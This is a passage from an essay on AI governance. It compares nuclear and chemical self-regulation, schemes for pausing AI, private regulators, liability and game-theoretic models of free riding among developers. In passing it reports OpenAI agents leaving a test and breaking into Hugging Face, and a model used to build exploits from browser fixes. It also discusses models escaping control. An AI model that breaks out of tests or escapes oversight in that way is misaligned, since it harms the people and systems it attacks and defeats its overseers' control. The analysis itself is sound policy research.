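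The threat to close reactors was also believable because utilities had other ways to make electricity. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which people consider too essential to shut down. If businesses and governments come to depend on a few AI models in the same way, a threat to switch those models off will be much less believable.

The NRC has sometimes lacked the will to act. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2001 NRC inspectors prepared an emergency order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio because they suspected corrosion. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances. A few months later workers found that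 corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor vessel's steel. INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage either.

### Chemical makers without sanctions

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme set out more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. Using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to reduce waste. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had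 not expelled any member for falling short.

In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that level. Then they compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members.

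A study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, found no evidence that joining made companies cut emissions faster. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to join. Because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways the statistics could not fully adjust for. Emissions are also a poor measure of preparation for accidents, which was one of the programme's aims. But if shame and shared advice were powerful enough on their own, they should have had some visible effect on emissions over six years.

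Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes the difficulties of self-regulation programmes partly to free riding and partly to poor performers, which may join to share the reputation of good performers. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care. The industry may still have benefited, since Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes the association's environmental work as a tool to discourage new regulation that would have raised its members' costs. A threat of regulation can therefore lead an industry to do just enough to avoid being regulated.

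Chemical plants had a federal regulator too, so having a state does not explain why INPO did better. INPO sent its own inspectors instead of letting companies grade themselves, and it could turn to a regulator with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The nuclear industry was also smaller, with about 100 utilities owning a share of a plant in 1991. Two industries are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most, but the chemical makers later moved closer to INPO's model. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the companies had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

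### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for frontier AI developers that can run with or without a state. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and all the developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the model's developer has investigated the problem and put adequate protections in place. Because they all stop, a developer that finds a danger does not fall behind by admitting it.

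| Version | Who tests the models | Who makes developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
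| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A government regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the easiest to achieve and the least desirable. A contract is more binding, but they point out that many courts would order a company to pay damages rather than to stop. A developer that expected to earn $2 billion by carrying on could treat a $500 million penalty as a cost of doing business. They also doubt that developers would sign such a contract, and competition law might forbid it.

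They think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible. A single auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and could see inside the models. But developers may be unwilling to give one organisation the power to cost them billions. The auditor also has no power over a developer that cancels its contract, unless a government makes having an auditor a condition of doing business.

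Some of the hardest decisions remain open in all four versions. Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a model must be to fail its test, or how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop work. If developers use different auditors, a developer that is behind may try to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. A pause also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The tests themselves can be dangerous, so a scheme that relies on them needs rules for running them safely. Alaga and Schuett warned of this danger almost three years before OpenAI's agents left their test and broke into Hugging Face.

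### Licensed private regulators

Another design gives private companies the regulator's daily work. In "Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance" (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market that would work roughly as follows:

1. A government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that result.
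3. Each AI developer must hire one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulators write detailed rules for their clients and check that they follow them.
5. The government audits the private regulators and takes away the licences of those that fail.

Private regulators can pay salaries closer to the industry's, and competition gives them a reason to find cheaper ways of making AI safe. Several governments could license the same regulator, which would help developers who work across borders. The government only has to judge results, which is easier than writing technical rules for models that change every few months.

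Judging regulators by their results works best for harms that happen often enough to count, such as crashes of self-driving cars. Suppose a government wants the chance of a catastrophe kept below 1 in 1,000 a year, and a lax regulator lets it rise to 1 in 100. That regulator still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. To catch the problem in time, the government would have to examine the regulator's methods, which takes much of the expertise that a market of regulators was supposed to make unnecessary.

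California adopted part of this idea in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets up Independent Verification Organizations, outside bodies that assess AI models and systems and must show that they have suitable expertise. According to a California State Senate press release, the framework is voluntary and the state's Government Operations Agency will direct it from 1 January. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* adds that the assessments would cover risks and safeguards. AB 1405, according to CIO Dive, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

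An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further by creating a commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI, along with procedures for suspending auditors, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the signed law, assessment is voluntary, so it lacks the pressure that made INPO hard to ignore, and a developer that expects a bad result need not ask for an assessment. The White House accord that six technology companies signed the same month is also voluntary. Developers in California could still come under pressure to be assessed if customers, insurers or courts begin to treat those without an assessment as careless.

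### Liability and insurance

Courts can back up self-regulation without any new agency. If a developer must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to take care even when no official has told it how. It also has a reason to hire a good evaluator, since an evaluator who finds a fault may save it from paying much more in damages.

However, liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion, and a $10 billion safeguard would cut the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would reduce the public's expected loss by $25 billion. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $2.5 billion in expected payments, and it does not buy the safeguard. Liability would give it enough reason to do so only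 if its assets exceeded $2 trillion. Liability also could not be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone, because no courts would remain.

Compulsory insurance helps with losses somewhat larger than a developer could pay, because the developer pays for the risk in advance through its premiums. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents may also demand inspections. American nuclear law also makes reactor operators contribute to the cost of one another's accidents. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that this gave utilities the motive to create INPO, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a direct financial reason to watch the others. But the nuclear pool covers only about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. If an accident cost much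 more, taxpayers or the victims would bear the rest.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested a way around the limit in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). Courts would award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If careless testing led to 100 minor incidents for every $5 trillion disaster, adding $50 billion to the damages for each minor incident would cover the expected cost in advance, while the developer can still pay. But nobody knows the true ratio, and a developer ordered to pay $50 billion for a break-in that did little damage would fight the award hard in court.

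### Too weak or too much like a state

Karpf worries that inspectors go easy on the companies they depend on, and this happened at INPO even though its members had good reason to fear one another's accidents. INPO at first circulated its reports throughout the industry to shame poor performers. Rees, whom Taylor and Wolak quote, found that its officials were "pulling their punches" because the chief executives worried about what the reports might expose. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive said this made discussions more candid, but it also left outsiders knowing less. INPO's founders had wanted directors from outside the industry but ended up with a board of utility executives.

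An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows that how inspectors are paid can matter a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the standard. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose work other inspectors double-checked. "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports that these auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that their factories reduced their pollution. The remedy could work for AI evaluators too, but it needs an authority that can collect the money, assign the evaluators and stop developers from choosing friendlier ones.

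Defenders of voluntary coordination object to that authority. If a government decides who may evaluate a model, what standard they apply and whether a developer can refuse them, it is regulating AI, even if the inspectors work for a private company. Established developers could also help write standards that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet, which is the regulatory capture that Sacks fears.

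A licensed regulator does differ from a ministry, but only in degree. In a regulatory market, a developer can leave a slow or incompetent regulator for a better one, which it can't do with a ministry. It can also leave a strict regulator for a lenient one, unless the government catches the lenient one first. The government therefore needs enough skill to judge a handful of regulators, though not necessarily every model.

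A state can also back self-regulation only within its borders, which matters less for a reactor than for an AI model that somebody can train elsewhere. Mansbridge notes that no international state exists to do the four jobs she describes. For problems such as global warming, she thinks people will have to build institutions that can do those jobs without losing the local knowledge and commitment that make cooperation work.

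## How many developers must comply for the risk to fall

Any agreement on AI safety, with or without a state behind it, will probably leave some developers out. Sacks thinks two companies could slow frontier AI development by themselves, whereas in Bostrom's vulnerable world a single reckless party can ruin everyone. Who is right depends on how the parties' efforts combine, which varies by task.

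### Sum, best effort and weakest link

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest effort counts. Hirshleifer's example is an imaginary low-lying island, Anarchia, where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the greatest effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

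Suppose five developers put 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 units of effort into safety, and somebody offers to pay for 7 more.

| Rule | Total now | If the 7 units go to the least careful developer | If they go to one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Best effort | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Hirshleifer found that free riding is least severe under the weakest-link rule. A landowner who builds his wall too low floods his own fields, however high his neighbours build theirs. Under the best-shot rule, everyone else can contribute little once one party makes a large effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this ranking in experiments where players contributed one after another.

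Trust is easier when players take turns, because they can see what others have done. In "Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure" (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had players choose at the same time, with everyone's pay depending on the lowest effort in the group. Most pairs who played together repeatedly reached the highest effort, but groups of 14 to 16 fell to the lowest within a few rounds. A weakest-link risk, whose size is set by the least careful party, is therefore easiest to manage when the parties are few and can watch one another.

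The economist Scott Barrett applied the three rules to international problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). His example of a best effort is deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do alone and would have a strong reason to do. Slowing climate change follows the sum rule, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it.

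The eradication of smallpox is good evidence that countries can solve a weakest-link problem without a world government. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) cites estimates that eradication took about $100 million in international aid and saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. He thinks coordination should have been enough, since the last country with the disease would gain so much from eliminating it. Yet the campaign nearly failed. Some poor countries lacked the means to do their part, and rich ones gave little beyond what the World Health Organization's members had voted to require.

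The campaign also needed a working government almost everywhere. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short version of Barrett's argument, reports that the last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977. Somalia then had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate the people around him. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

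### Which AI tasks follow which rule

Safety research looks like a best effort. If one developer finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, everyone can use it, and nobody needs the other developers' consent. This favours voluntary action, provided somebody values the discovery enough to fund it. An American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines because polio threatened Americans. But Barrett's chapter cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's health research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that fell on the poorest people. AI safety research could be similarly lopsided, since developers have more reason to fix faults that annoy customers than to study dangers to other people.

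A safety method also protects people only where developers use it. If it makes a model slower or more expensive, the least careful developer may ignore it, so its use follows the weakest-link rule even though its discovery follows the best-effort rule. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work. In that case, a cautious developer that drops out of the race may be unable to do the most useful research.

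Preventing a dangerous release is the clearest weakest-link task. If five developers can each build a model that would help someone make a biological weapon, and four of them keep theirs locked away, an attacker will use the fifth. People disagree about how many developers must comply. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, notes that the world could deal with climate change without Monaco, because Monaco emits so little. Similarly, a developer whose models are too weak to be dangerous can release them freely. But nobody knows how capable a model must be to be dangerous, and a developer whose models are harmless now may build a dangerous one next year.

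General defences, such as updating software and preparing for pandemics, partly follow the sum rule. Each hospital that secures its computers leaves attackers with one fewer target. But attackers also look for gaps, so one company that sells custom DNA without checking its customers can undo the checks of all the others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report of a similar gap in software security. Researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000.

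Barrett's chapter also treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem. No country can count on all the others to stop an attack, so he expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Those stockpiles would also make one developer's mistake less deadly, which is a reason not to treat any AI risk as a pure weakest link. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) analyses intermediate "weaker-link" cases, in which every contribution counts but the smallest matter most. The weaker-link model probably describes most AI risks better than Hirshleifer's extreme version.

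### One careless developer out of five

Suppose four developers each have a 0.99 chance of getting through a year without causing a disaster, and a fifth has a 0.80 chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.99⁴ × 0.80, or about 0.77.

| Change | Chance of no disaster in a year | Chance of no disaster in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.27 |
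| One careful developer goes from 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| All four careful developers become perfect | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| All five halve their own chance of causing a disaster | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The careless developer goes from 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Even if the four careful developers became perfect, the public's yearly chance of disaster would fall only from 23% to 20%. Bringing the fifth up to their standard would cut it to 5%. If all five adopted a safety method from one party's research, the risk might fall as much as the fourth row shows, but this large gain depends on the careless developer using the method.

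Independence is a strong assumption, because developers train their models in similar ways and a flaw in one may be present in all. Disasters would then tend to come in the same years, and the chance of a year with none would be higher than the table shows. Finding and publishing a fix for a shared flaw would also be unusually valuable.

The careless developer has the most to gain from improving. If it valued avoiding a disaster at 100 units, going from 0.80 to 0.99 would be worth about 18 units to it. A careful developer with the same values would gain only 0.7 by going from 0.99 to 0.999. Hirshleifer was optimistic for this reason, but the remedy depends on why the careless developer has not already improved. It may underestimate the danger, in which case evidence could change its mind, or it may lack money or skill, in which case the others could help, as rich countries helped poor ones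 with smallpox. But if it is careless because most of the damage would fall on other people, somebody has to pay it to improve or penalise it for not improving.

### Two experiments on avoiding a shared loss

If the danger threatens developers themselves, fear might be enough to make them cooperate. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested this with 30 groups of six students in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The group had to collect €120, or €20 each on average. If it succeeded, the students kept what they had left. If it failed, they risked losing all of it, and they knew the probability from the start.

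| Chance of losing everything after failure | Groups that reached the target | Average earnings if all pay €20 | Average earnings if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

When the chance of loss was 10%, failing made sense, because the protection cost more than it was worth to the students. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because members of those groups stood to be five times better off if they all paid their share than if nobody paid. Half of these groups still missed the target, mostly by a narrow margin. A developer might therefore decline to give up half its wealth to prevent a catastrophe it considers 10% likely, and even at 90% it might wait too long for others to pay.

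Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different kind of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 at stake, and could buy up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each member earned 5 cents for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges.

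Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Students cooperated just as well when they knew the threshold but not the exact loss, only that it would be between €10 and €20. In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and students learned what it was only after buying their chips. Cooperation collapsed in these groups, and they almost always suffered the loss.

The results differ because uncertainty about the threshold changes what one more chip is worth. If the group has 149 chips and needs 150, the student who buys the last one pays at most €1 and avoids losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of that loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the usual 5 cents added, a chip that costs €1 returns 20 cents to the buyer but €2 to the ten students together. Uncertainty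 therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

If the possible thresholds covered a range of 15 chips or fewer, the last €1 chip would again be worth buying. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in "Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points" (2014), and students did cooperate much better when it was narrow. According to "Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change", players contribute more with even an uncertain threshold than with none.

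AI developers are more like the students who didn't know the threshold. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to escape control permanently, and experts' estimates differ by far more than the range of thresholds in the experiment. Tests that narrowed this uncertainty could help developers cooperate even if the tests made no model safer. But unlike the students, who could see when their group was falling short, developers might cross a dangerous threshold without noticing.

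The amounts of money matter less than how the games were set up. The students risked tens of euros that the experimenters had given them, had no investors or customers, and bore the entire loss themselves. A developer could earn billions by carrying on, and outsiders would bear most of the damage, so it has a weaker reason to cooperate on both counts. But developers can talk for months and sign contracts, while Milinski's students couldn't talk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped groups in a similar game, mainly because cooperative players kept contributing when the group fell behind, but that it didn't change how the true free riders behaved.

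In all these games, generous players could make up for selfish ones because only the group's total counted. Developers cannot make up for one another in this way when the task is to prevent a dangerous release. The games' success rates therefore probably overstate how often developers would succeed, at least where they do not bear most of the loss.

### How long a small group stays small

As long as only a few developers can build a dangerous model, the risk falls if those few are willing to comply. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing the gap between two models' scores by 14 gives a rough gap in years. The table does this for some leading models of spring 2026.

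| Developer and model | Score | Months behind OpenAI, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot (China), Kimi K2.6, open-weight | 151.6 | 6.6 |

The scores are uncertain enough that the true order of the American companies may be different, and a company may have stronger models that it hasn't released. Still, the table fits badly with Sacks's claim of a duopoly, at least in capability. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped that spring, Google would have passed them both in two or three months, and Meta about a month later. If all four had stopped, Moonshot would have needed six or seven months to catch up, or perhaps longer, because followers can learn from the leaders by training on their models' answers, and Moonshot would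 have had no newer models to learn from.

Other estimates of the Chinese lag are similar. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Those lags are consistent with the performance gap of only 2.7% that Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites from Stanford University's AI Index, because a small difference in performance can take months to close. In the table above, for example, Moonshot's score is just 5% below OpenAI's.

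Open-weight models matter most for weakest-link risks, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. In May 2026, Epoch AI put their lag behind the best closed models at four months, or 8 points. If models improve by 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such estimates vary because capabilities rise in jumps as new models are released, so the lag depends on which earlier model the follower is compared with. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which is the most relevant figure for attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

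An agreement limited to the leading American developers would therefore leave roughly half a year before others reached the same level. That is long enough for the 60-to-90-day waiting period in Amodei's plan and for repairing a lot of vulnerable software. But once somebody releases a dangerous model's weights, the agreement would have to include everyone with a computer able to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

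### Keeping the group small by controlling chips

Advocates of a small group can reply that limiting access to chips could protect its lead. The large data centres that train frontier models need thousands of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies design and make. If outsiders couldn't get the chips, they would fall further behind, and the agreement would need to cover only the developers who had them.

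The evidence that chip controls work is mixed. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and no Chinese developer has taken the lead, although nobody can say how much of their lag the restrictions caused. But followers have needed much less computing power than the leaders to reach the same level. By Epoch AI's estimates, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its January 2026 model, Kimi K2.5, with about 6 × 10^24 operations. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which xAI had released half a year earlier and trained with more than 80 times as many operations. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but the gap would still be large if it were several times too high. Kimi K2.5 also falls below the threshold of 10^25 operations in Amodei's June proposal. Chip controls could therefore keep followers behind the leaders while doing much less to stop them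 from reaching a fixed level of danger.

States also impose the controls on chips. American officials decide which chips companies may export, and the Dutch government licenses exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chip makers could in theory refuse to supply reckless developers on their own. But each would lose sales to any competitor that didn't refuse, so they face the same collective-action problem as developers, and a joint boycott could break antitrust law. Blomquist and colleagues warn that restrictions on AI exports could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". The countries left out would then have more reason to build their own chip industry and less reason to join an agreement that others had written.

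## Whether cheap bargaining ends free riding

Even when only a few developers or governments have to comply, each may hope the others will comply without it. Krier's AI agents would let all of them bargain at almost no cost, and Coase argued that people who can bargain freely reach the most valuable arrangement. People who use this argument usually assume that everyone takes part in the bargaining.

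Dixit and Mancur Olson dropped this assumption in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000). They argued that a deal is fully voluntary only if people may also decline to negotiate, so they split the process into two stages. First, each party decides whether to join. Then those who joined bargain at no cost and can bind one another. Those who stayed out are not bound, but they still enjoy any public good that the others pay for.

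### Six developers and one safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs 25 and would be worth 10 to each of six developers, or 60 in total. Those who join in building it share the cost equally. They build it only if at least three join, because two would gain just 20 between them, while three would gain 30.

| Developers who join | Do they build it? | Each joiner's net gain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
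| 0, 1 or 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1.67 | 10 |
| 4 | Yes | 3.75 | 10 |
| 5 | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | Yes | 5.83 | – |

It is stable for exactly three developers to join. If one of them left, the safeguard would not get built and the leaver would lose 1.67. If a fourth joined, it would get 3.75 instead of the 10 it already gets for free. With four or more members, each would do better by leaving. But it is also stable for nobody to join, because one developer alone could not afford the safeguard.

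There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, and each developer prefers the ten that leave it out. Bargaining can't settle which three join, because the developers decide whether to join before bargaining starts. If nothing distinguishes them, a natural assumption is that each joins with the same probability *p*. That is stable only if joining and staying out are equally good on average, since otherwise every developer would pick the better option.

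Joining pays if exactly two others join, because the newcomer then makes the safeguard possible and gains 1.67. If three or more others join, the newcomer pays for something it would have had anyway. The two effects balance when

10*p*²(1 − *p*)³ × 1.67 = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² × 6.25 + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) × 5 + *p*⁵ × 4.17

which gives *p* ≈ 0.195. At that probability, a developer deciding whether to join faces these odds:

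| Other developers who join | Chance | What a developer gains by joining too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 74.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4.8% | −6.25 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −5 |
| 5 | 0.03% | −4.17 |

The chance that at least three of the six join is about 9%. The developers therefore fail about 91% of the time to build a safeguard worth more than twice its cost, even though bargaining is free and they all know the numbers. Adding more beneficiaries lowers the chance further. If twelve developers would each gain 10 and the cost stayed at 25, the safeguard would be worth 120, but the chance of getting it would fall to about 5%.

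Cheaper bargaining still helps. Suppose that merely taking part costs each of the six developers 0.2, for lawyers and meetings. Under the same assumption of equal probabilities, nobody joins at that cost, or at any cost above about 0.08, which is less than 1% of what the safeguard is worth to each developer. AI agents that brought this cost close to zero would therefore raise the chance of a safeguard from zero to 9%, but reducing the cost further would not raise the chance above 9%.

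The random version is the pessimistic one, because real developers differ in size, talk to one another and can sometimes agree on who should go first, which would get them to one of the outcomes with three joiners. Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested the two-stage game in a laboratory. Their players fell short of full efficiency but did better than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly in larger groups. However, letting players talk before they chose whether to join did surprisingly little to help them reach the efficient outcome.

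### Waiting for others to build, and refusing to build without them

A defender of Coase can object that the example leaves out property rights, since the outsiders enjoy the safeguard without the owners' permission. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, therefore looked at goods whose owners can exclude others. They imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poorer one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families split the cost of the good cable equally, each gains 8.

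But one family can refuse to discuss the purchase and offer to pay for a connection later. The other family's best option is then to buy the poorer cable and sell access for 10, half of what access is worth. It ends up with 5, while the family that waited gets 10. Each family would therefore rather wait, and if both do, the island gets no cable. A safety-testing tool that a developer can license to its competitors is the same kind of good. Every developer would like to use one, but each may hope to buy it from someone else.

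The example assumes that a family that commits itself to ignoring offers also gives up the chance to make one first, which Ellingsen and Paltseva acknowledge is debatable. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) found that two parties bargain to an efficient result, but that with three or more, public goods can still fall short because some parties deliberately stay out. This somewhat supports Sacks's idea that two companies could agree on a slowdown between themselves, provided that Google and Meta don't matter.

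Okada (2022), in *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities*, makes a better case for Coase by allowing negotiations to restart. Three players have 1 unit each, and every unit spent on a public good gives each player 0.6. If all three spend their unit, each ends up with 1.8. If one keeps their unit and the other two spend theirs, the outsider ends up with 2.2 and the others with 1.2 each.

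However, the two don't have to go ahead. The three players get a total of 4.6 with one outside and would get 5.4 with everyone in, so they would all gain from another round of talks. If the two have already signed a deal, they bargain from a weak position, and an equal split of the extra 0.8 leaves them with about 1.47 each. They do better to sign nothing until the outsider returns, which gets them 1.8 each. The outsider can foresee this, so it has no reason to stay out. Okada proves that everyone can join at once in equilibrium, provided there is only a small chance that talks end permanently after each round.

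This is probably the best theoretical argument for AI tools. Human negotiators might manage ten rounds before a company's next training run, while AI agents could manage thousands, so waiting another round would add almost no delay. But Okada also assumes that contracts are binding and that players can pay one another. The two insiders must also be able to wait safely. If they believe an accident could happen next month, it would be dangerous for them to bluff by refusing to build a safeguard until a third company joins.

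The same technology could help the outsider. An outside developer could program its agent to ignore every offer for a year, then let others inspect the code. The insiders would gain nothing by holding out for that year, so they might as well build the safeguard themselves.

### How many countries sign

Governments also choose whether to join, and no court can make them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how large a treaty can become under those conditions. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, he works through an example with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution a country removes is worth 10 to every country, but each additional unit costs that country more to remove. Members remove the amount that is best for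 them as a group, and each outsider removes the amount that is best for itself.

| Members | Pollution each member removes | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

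With two members, an outsider gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, so Barrett assumes it joins. With three, an outsider gets 6,200 but would get only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out. A treaty of three achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

Even countries that deal with one another year after year can't credibly threaten to abandon a treaty forever if anyone cheats. Once somebody had cheated, they would all gain by forgiving the cheat and starting again, and the cheat would know it. Barrett therefore counts only the punishments that the others would still want to carry out. On that basis, large treaties survive mainly where they achieve little. In one set of simulations in the FAO report, rich countries pay poorer ones to protect wildlife. When the benefits were set so low that cooperation would add only 0.2 units for twenty donors, up to 23 countries could sustain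 it in full. When the benefits were set high enough to add 1,823 units, no more than three could.

These results are less discouraging for AI than for climate change. Barrett found that a small group of countries can sometimes achieve a great deal, and only a few countries have frontier developers. His model also adds up every country's effort, which suits joint funding of safety research better than a ban on dangerous releases, where a country that lets its own developers cheat may be the one that suffers. The size of a stable group depends on such details, and Okada notes that in models of this type it can be any number below the full membership.

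### What the parties keep to themselves

We have assumed so far that everyone knows what a safeguard is worth to everyone else. In practice, a developer knows roughly what a three-month delay would cost it, while others have to guess. If the developer might be compensated for waiting, it has a strong incentive to exaggerate that cost.

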